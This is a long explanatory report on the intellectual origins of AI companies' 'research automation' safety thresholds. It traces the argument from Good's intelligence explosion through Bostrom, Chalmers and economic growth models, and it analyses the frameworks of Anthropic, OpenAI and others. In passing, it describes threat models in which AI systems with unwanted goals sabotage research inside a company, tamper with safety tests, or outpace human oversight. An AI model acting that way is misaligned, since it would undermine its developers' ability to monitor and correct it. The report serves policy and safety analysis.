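# Where the AI Research Automation Threshold Came From

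## What the research automation threshold is and how its sources can be traced

The research automation threshold is a provision in the safety policies of several AI companies. It sets a level of skill at AI research, and a company whose model reaches that level is supposed to strengthen its precautions. Most of these policies have similar provisions for hacking and for help with biological weapons. Doing research harms nobody directly, but the companies worry that AI systems able to build better AI systems could speed up progress, perhaps very sharply, while people lose track of the work.

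The worry about AI automating its own research is older than the companies that now set thresholds for it. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI until years of progress fit into months or less. Finding out whether today's thresholds come from that argument or only resemble it means examining documents and the people involved.

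Six organisations appear repeatedly in this report. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Epoch AI is a research institute that gathers data on computing power, algorithms and model performance. Forethought is a small research non-profit that studies how a rapid transition to advanced AI might go.

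### What AI researchers do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The paper divides the work roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, make things run more efficiently and build datasets.

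Suppose a team wants a model to handle long documents with less computation. Somebody has to come up with an idea, plan a small trial, program it, run it on a cluster of chips, and judge whether any gain would hold up in a model a thousand times larger. An AI system could take over any one of these steps without being much use at the others.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers which steps of AI research would be automated first. All eight pointed to coding and debugging, and none expected AI to do much of the work of forming hypotheses or interpreting results within five years. They disagreed about pace. Two thought that AI agents would by then implement experiments from a plain description, while one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer to being right. Two years later, Chan, Winter and colleagues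 (2026) wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems produce most of the code inside the companies that build them.

"Automation" has no single meaning in this literature. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which would include a useful coding assistant. The thresholds mostly concern a much more advanced stage, where AI systems do the work of whole researchers or visibly change the pace of the field. Toner and colleagues also count the design of better chips as part of the research, while Owen leaves it out. Whether chip design is included affects how sudden a change could be. A better algorithm can be used in the research process almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

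### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

To say that AI progress has doubled its pace, one needs a unit of progress. One such unit is effective compute, which combines training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model, with algorithmic efficiency, which improves when researchers find methods that get the same performance from fewer operations. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective compute has grown by a factor of K if the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times the training compute.

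Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a company normally triples its compute each year and its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If progress runs at double the rate, two normal years of gains fit into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute grows that year by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18.

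This matters for research automation because better software does not make chips arrive faster, at least not in the same year. If compute still grows only threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the overall pace through software alone therefore means tripling the pace of software progress.

Doubling researchers' speed also does not necessarily double the rate of progress. An earlier wording of Anthropic's threshold could have meant either one, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not the productivity of its staff. Effective compute is a rough unit. Anthropic said that how to measure it was an open research question, and counted improvements made after the main training run in months of calendar time because it had no better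 method.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first one to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe its thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts the company policies among the foundations of that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets such laws but kept its older voluntary framework as the basis, so the voluntary texts are still the place to look for the reasoning behind the thresholds.

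In a framework, a capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they examined fully, defined as four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated later improvements. If it is, they work out how someone could do serious harm with it, test a version without its safety training, try hard to get its best performance, and estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the model is far enough below each threshold.

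If the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it and must apply safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft. Others limit what users can do with the model. If those safeguards were not in place, the policy called for restrictions on release and on further training.

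OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would suffice for Critical, so it committed to halting further development at that level until it had. These requirements can apply even when OpenAI is unsure whether a model has reached a level. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, after assessing earlier models as High.

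The obligations attached to a threshold can change while the threshold stays the same. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself. It promises delay in some competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. It argues that if a careful company stops on its own, careless ones may set the pace.

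### Why research automation is a different sort of danger

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compares cover biological or chemical weapons. Six name AI R&D as a threat: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic.

OpenAI's biological and hacking thresholds concern attacks. At the High level for biology, a model gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and the harm is that terrorists attack more often and kill people. For hacking, the targets are power grids or company networks. OpenAI describes a different risk for what it calls AI self-improvement, in which new capabilities and new risks appear faster than its oversight can identify and reduce them. This risk comes from changes in the speed of progress and in who does the work, and it involves no attacker or particular victim.

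Toner and colleagues connect each of those changes to a risk. When AI systems do more of the research, people see and understand less of it, and a system with unwanted goals could use its position to pursue them. When research goes faster, everyone from engineers to legislators has less time to notice a problem and respond. Each risk makes the other worse, since faster research leaves less time for review. The experts at their workshop broadly agreed that an extreme version of this is possible, but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

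The safeguards differ accordingly. OpenAI requires protection against both theft and misuse at the High level for biology, but only against theft at the High level for self-improvement. At its lower research threshold, Anthropic required both theft protection and a written case that the model's own misaligned goals would not lead to disaster. It later explained that the threat at this level comes from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and generally does not depend on stolen weights, which would make the written case the more important of the two requirements.

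Companies disagree about whether faster research needs a threshold of its own. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because it considers a hard-to-track acceleration a distinct risk, and perhaps one that can't be remedied. Meta takes roughly the view that faster research is dangerous only because of what it produces, such as a model that helps with weapons, and that companies already test for that. In the passages METR collects, Meta treats automated research as something that may enhance a model's other abilities, and takes it into account when testing for those. Amazon has a research threshold, but it also explains the danger in terms of the weapons and hacking models that faster research might yield.

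The objection assumes that the ordinary tests catch each new danger as it arrives. It fails if progress can outrun the testing cycle, so that a model passes in spring and its successor far exceeds the safety limit by summer, or if AI systems do so much of the research that they could tamper with the tests. A company with a separate threshold for research presumably believes at least one of these things, and the first is a modest version of Good's argument. This similarity is a reason to suspect that the threshold descends from Good's argument, but it doesn't prove that it does.

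### What counts as evidence of influence

Evidence that an outside idea shaped a policy comes in several strengths. From strongest to weakest:

1. The policy cites or links to the source.
2. The company has published a rationale that states the argument, without saying where the argument came from.
3. The company acknowledges an adviser or a commissioned study.
4. The company and the supposed source share staff or funders.
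5. The two texts resemble each other, and there is nothing more to go on.

The sections that follow grade each claim of influence on this scale.

Citations are the best evidence available, but each one shows the source only of the specific point it supports. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had designed its policy in the spirit of a framework introduced by METR, and linked to it, which settles where the general form came from. In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth from compute, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. The first two figures have links to Epoch AI, and the third is marked as an informal estimate. The links show that Epoch AI's data went into the definition of a research threshold, but not that Epoch AI persuaded anyone to adopt one.

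In that policy, Anthropic also links to a 2023 paper to explain the idea of improving a model without expensive retraining. The paper's first author, Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, is well known for work on how fast AI progress might accelerate, but the link is very weak evidence that this work shaped the threshold. OpenAI says in footnotes that its reporting procedure parallels Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing categories, but neither footnote concerns the self-improvement threshold.

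A published rationale shows that the company held the argument, or at least was willing to endorse it publicly. Anthropic justified adding a research threshold in October 2024 by arguing that rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks, but it named no source for the argument. In July 2026 it wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. This later statement is good evidence of what the company meant in 2026, but weaker evidence of what it meant in 2024.

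Other sources are harder to trace. Anthropic said that commissioned research reports and expert forecasters had helped it decide which capabilities to prioritise, but did not name them. Personal connections are easier to find. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson of Forethought wrote a 2026 paper with Chan and others, so their circles evidently overlap. But that paper cannot have influenced a threshold from 2024, and co-authors do not necessarily get their ideas from one another.

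METR reprints a threshold from Magic that includes the phrase "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic uses the same phrase without the word "compute". The wording alone doesn't show whether one company copied the other, both listened to the same adviser, or both picked up the jargon of a small field.

The order of the scale is debatable, especially in the middle. A named adviser shows how an idea could have reached the company, which an unsourced rationale does not. The rationale still ranks higher because it shows that the argument was present, whereas the adviser may have been consulted about something else. A more serious problem is that companies write these policies as operating rules, not scholarship. They footnote a growth rate because someone may want to check it, but they seldom footnote an idea that their staff have known for years. The scale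 will therefore tend to overstate the influence of whoever supplied the numbers and understate that of an old, familiar argument like Good's.

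## 1951 to 2014: the argument that machines could design better machines

### From thinking machines to machine designers

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines could think. He expected such machines to surpass human abilities before long and eventually to take control, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not suggest that they would design their own successors.

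That idea came from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to make serving people their aim.

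The better-known version is his "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, traces it to talks in 1962 and 1963 and dates the final text to May 1964. It came out the following year. The argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
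2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step follows from the first two, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at design. The fourth does not follow, because the better machine might be only slightly better, take ten years to build, or be very hard to improve on. Good also starts the process with a machine far more capable than any human, whereas today's thresholds mostly concern AI that can do a researcher's job.

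The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the argument to a much larger audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up all progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence, so each step would come sooner than the last. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. Vinge's account, like Good's, therefore makes runaway progress depend on automating design.

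The predicted dates were poor. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. Darrach (1970), a magazine article, reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Vinge was more cautious and allowed until 2030. The missed forecasts suggest that these men badly underestimated how hard it is to build the first such machine, but they are weaker evidence about what happens after someone builds it.

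### How fast the gains can shrink

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to make opponents choose which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, numbered the premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is that, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
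4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Each line holds only absent "defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He allowed more time than Vinge did, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades.

For the second premise he relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better does not produce geniuses. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because researchers can refine it and run it for longer.

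The third premise is Good's argument again, and it rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the one that designed it, the 49th generation after the first is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on. Capability would then level off about 21 percent above where it started.

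Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, made the same objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each improvement were half the size of the last, a system could improve itself infinitely many times and never more than double its intelligence. Walsh thought most AI research had roughly followed this pattern, with easy gains early and great difficulty later.

Halving is a steep decline, though. If gains again start at 10 percent but each is 95 percent as large as the one before, the ceiling is about seven times the starting level. So the argument can still work with some diminishing returns, as long as the gains hold up for enough generations. The length of a generation also matters. Forty-nine generations take about four years at one a month, and nearly a century at one every two years. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the fastest kind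 of growth would probably end once generations could not get any shorter.

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to continued gains, but offered Turing as a counterexample. He argued that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Thorstad also argued that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not design computers. Thorstad's argument is stronger, because one anecdote cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

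Chalmers had anticipated part of the complaint. He pointed out that the argument does not require general intelligence, only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. His example was programming, since better programmers might write AI systems that program better still. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would also grow to the extent that they correlate with programming skill or with the ability to build systems that have them.

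Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approached the same question through economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return an AI would get from using its abilities to improve those same abilities. He had earlier promoted the idea of a "seed AI", a system built to understand and rewrite itself, which could start well below human level.

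Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had pushed k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show that small differences in returns, and in how quickly they arrive, can separate a controllable process from an uncontrollable one, not to prove that AI would behave like uranium.

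The quick returns for an AI are those that need no new chip factories. It could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers. Forethought and others later called runaway improvement that needs only better software a "software intelligence explosion". At the other extreme, Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries have already been made and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would.

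### Bostrom's ratio, with numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to get one more unit of intelligence. Once the system helps with its own design, optimization power grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

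*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall's critique of the book, breaks Bostrom's case into separate propositions. One is that if a system works on improving itself and recalcitrance is low enough, its intelligence will increase faster and faster. Another is that recalcitrance for machine intelligence really is low. The formula helps with the first claim but can't establish that recalcitrance is low.

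In one of Bostrom's hypothetical cases, summarised by Thorstad, outside researchers working at a constant rate have been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. The system can now contribute as much design effort as they do, and its contribution will rise in proportion to its capability. Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance, the effort needed to improve the system by one more unit, halves each time capability doubles.

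If the researchers' effort counts as 1, the system also contributes 1 at the start, for a total of 2. Once its capability has doubled, it contributes 2, for a total of 3. Each unit of improvement then takes half as much effort as at the start, so capability grows three times as fast. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second under five and the third under three. Capability has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. At 18 months the equation gives infinity, so presumably something outside the equation would limit growth before then.

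Everything else can stay the same, including the initial speed, while the assumption about recalcitrance changes:

| As capability rises, one more unit of improvement gets | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| easier, in inverse proportion (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| neither easier nor harder | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| harder, in direct proportion | about 15 months | about 2,100 years |

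After six months the three cases look fairly similar, with capability at about 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 times its starting level. After a year the gap is obvious, at about 3.8 times against 2.2 and 1.8, but in Bostrom's case the equation gives infinity only six months later. Anyone who saw only the first few months would have trouble telling an explosion from a slowdown, which is a problem for any policy that depends on spotting the explosion early.

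To support the idea that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposed that capability had been doubling about every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Thorstad objects that the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling was not constant but rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects to treating hardware as intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

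The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell enormously, much as Bostrom's model requires. But Bostrom needed to know how hard it had become to add intelligence, and these figures only cover transistors.

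He still thought it highly likely that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would be fast (minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years). The 18-month case is a moderate takeoff.

### One runaway system or a faster economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted that AI could transform the world but doubted that a single system could race ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

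Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's position as he understood it, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this account, economic growth comes from vast numbers of people making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds. One AI would be tiny compared with an economy of seven billion people, so AI would improve mainly through the world's combined research and only slightly through any one system's work on itself. As AI labour became cheaper, it would do more of the world's thinking, and growth would speed up gradually. Even so, Hanson expected the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year, rather than over decades as it does today.

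Yudkowsky replied that economic history has no example of a mind redesigning itself. Agriculture, science and computers made people richer, but nobody could use the gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. He argued that an AI could do the equivalent of all three. He also argued from human evolution that intelligence does not get exponentially harder to improve. If it did, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

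The reply gives good reason not to treat past growth as a limit, but less reason to expect one system to get far ahead of the rest. An AI that can rewrite its code still has to find changes worth making, and competitors may find or copy them too. AI companies now worry about a situation somewhere between the two positions, in which a company uses many copies of its own model to do its research. Such a company is small compared with the world economy, but it has its own feedback loop and can keep the results to itself for a while.

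### Whether fast growth would last

Thorstad's main objection to both Chalmers and Bostrom is that machines many times more intelligent than people would require growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. He regards that as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026.

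Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown in AI. Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Bottlenecks also limit the total gain. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chip plants take time and billions of dollars to build, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

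One answer is that research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Drug companies have to hire people, while a company with an AI researcher can copy it. Economists later used growth models to try to work out whether copying would add researchers fast enough.

Copies may not be as good as new colleagues, though. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued about this with a reader after announcing *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics that he wrote with Tom Davidson. Kirk-Giannini thought that if a machine could duplicate Ava, a talented AI researcher, the copies might well be better than ordinary recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates over time. The reader agreed for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share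 all her blind spots. That objection seems right for exact copies, but it is less clear for copies that go on to learn different things.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But as Yudkowsky points out, a fixed gap in Elo always means the same chance of winning. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so steady growth in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The chess figures don't show which scale is appropriate, and for AI research the useful scale is presumably how much good research a system does.

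The best reply to Thorstad is to defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue is much easier to support than the strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. In his bottleneck example, where nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process could still run up to ten times faster. That would fall short of a singularity but far exceed the doubled pace in Anthropic's worked example. His critique is strong against Bostrom's thousandfold growth, but much weaker against the worry that progress could outpace a company's safety tests.

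### What a safety policy could take from the argument

These writers described how AI progress might speed itself up and identified the skill on which that depends, which could help a company looking for dangerous abilities. Testing whether a model can program, or do other parts of AI research, is much more practical than testing whether it "far surpasses" every human mind. Chalmers had already named programming as a skill that might amplify itself.

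Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not provide a warning level that anyone could measure. Good's machine already far surpasses people when the intelligence explosion begins. Vinge expected the trigger to come as a surprise. Yudkowsky hoped to learn whether self-improvement would take off, but doubted that anyone could calculate the critical point in advance, the way the physicist Enrico Fermi had for the Chicago pile. Bostrom came closest to a usable threshold. His calculation starts when a system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, but it includes no way to tell when that has happened.

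These writers also did not say that developers had a duty to stop at any particular point. Good's safety condition applied to the machine, which had to be docile, and Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations of the passage just before that condition. Yudkowsky deliberately set aside whether monitoring could prevent an intelligence explosion, to study the growth rates on their own. Chalmers discussed limiting AI systems' abilities or shaping their values, but he expected competition to push against such limits. When he spoke to cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first.

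Vinge had gone further and argued that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing unilaterally, but the fear of losing a race is so common that the similarity is weak evidence of where Anthropic got the argument.

Thorstad says the singularity hypothesis has shaped discussions of existential risk by organisations including Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He cites no document from either, so the claim is worth following up but is not yet evidence about any threshold. OpenAI's use of the term "intelligence explosion" in 2023 is a firmer link to Good, at least in vocabulary.

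## 2017 to 2023: growth models give the argument numbers

Economists had spent decades modelling how research makes an economy grow. To study an intelligence explosion, they mainly had to let AI do the research in their models. Aghion, Jones and Jones did this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They cited Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky for the idea that self-improving machines could bring unbounded growth, so this link to the older argument is documented.

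### When machines do the research

Aghion and colleagues treated AI as the latest stage of automation, after the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip. In their model, output comes from many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a huge amount of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another, and output depends mostly on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. This is why, as the economist William Baumol had noticed in the 1960s, sectors that become very productive, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share.

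They then applied the same model to research, which also consists of tasks, such as analysing data, solving equations and sequencing genomes. If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, technology ends up more advanced than it would have been, but growth eventually returns to its old rate because people still have to do the rest. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth stays higher without exploding, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. With complementary tasks, growth explodes only if AI does all of the research.

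The simplest equation in the paper for an explosion is

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Here A is the level of technology, and φ (phi) measures whether each advance makes the next one come faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^φ. If φ is above zero, the growth rate rises with every advance, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 1 and φ is 0.5, this takes two units of time. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if φ is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises.

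Growth can explode without complete automation. If tasks can replace one another a little more easily and new ideas raise output strongly enough, this can happen when machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research. The published proof had a mistake in its last step. In an annotated copy of the paper on his website, Charles Jones thanks Phil Trammell for finding and fixing it, and links to what he calls an elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

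Aghion and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that an explosion will happen. AI may never manage some essential task. Good ideas may run out, however good AI gets at finding them. Physical laws may also prevent an explosion. Computers do arithmetic about a hundred billion times faster than they did during the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. If each invention makes the previous one obsolete almost immediately, nobody can profit from the human part of research, and people may stop investing in it.

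The power plant example is a stronger argument against an explosion in economic output than against one in AI, because a company can improve its software a great deal without a better turbine. Running out of ideas is a more direct obstacle to an explosion in AI, and economists had a way to measure it.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones also helped produce the best-known measurements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) split growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each one. Research effort was rising and productivity was falling in every industry, product and firm it examined. In one example, Moore's law, the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites amounts to a fall in productivity of about 6.5 percent a year.

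This apparently strong evidence against an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how productivity is defined. Bloom and colleagues defined it as the percentage growth that each researcher produces. By that standard, someone who adds the same number of transistors to a chip every year becomes less productive every year. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* wondered why steady exponential growth should be the benchmark.

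Comparing doublings is more useful for a feedback loop. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to cancel out the benefit of more researchers. Progress stayed steady instead of accelerating because chip companies could not double their research staff every two years, though a company that can copy its AI researchers might be able to.

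### The condition for runaway progress

A standard growth equation, based on one that Jones published in 1995, makes this precise:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is now the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computation. R is the amount of research labour, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

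Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. It is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, because under steady growth the cumulative total rises at the same rate as the yearly amount. For chips, the calculation above gives an r of about 5.

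Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then proportional to A, so R = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. If they are equal, software keeps doubling at a constant pace. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The difference λ − β plays the same role as φ in the simpler equation. The threshold is r = 1, much like k = 1 in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy.

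If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4. When software doubles, research labour doubles too, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. But ideas have also become harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. The net effect is a factor of 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two, and software improves a thousandfold in just under three years. As in Bostrom's example, the equation reaches infinity, here before the end of the fourth year.

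If β stays at 0.5 but researchers get in one another's way more, so that λ is 0.35, then r is 0.7. Doubling research labour multiplies the pace by only 1.27, too little to offset the factor of 0.71, so each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling again takes six months, the tenth takes 15 months, and a thousandfold improvement takes more than eight years.

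If r is below 1, progress can't run away, but it can still speed up dangerously for a while. Suppose that in the second case full automation suddenly gives a company ten times as much research labour. The pace jumps by a factor of 10^0.35, or about 2.2, and software has to double nearly eight times before progress slows to its old speed. If software had been doubling once a year, this would take a little over five years. To keep up, a safety team would at first have to work at more than twice its usual pace.

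The derivation also leaves out that researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and that r could fall as software improves. Chan and colleagues report later central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

The equation for r describes what happens once AI does all the research. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI who later founded the Alignment Research Center, focused more on the period before that. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first. That system would already change the world a great deal, so growth should speed up well before the most powerful systems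 arrive.

Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year. The word "slow" is misleading because Christiano's slow takeoff could be over in a few years. AI Impacts, a research group, compares his definition with Bostrom's, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

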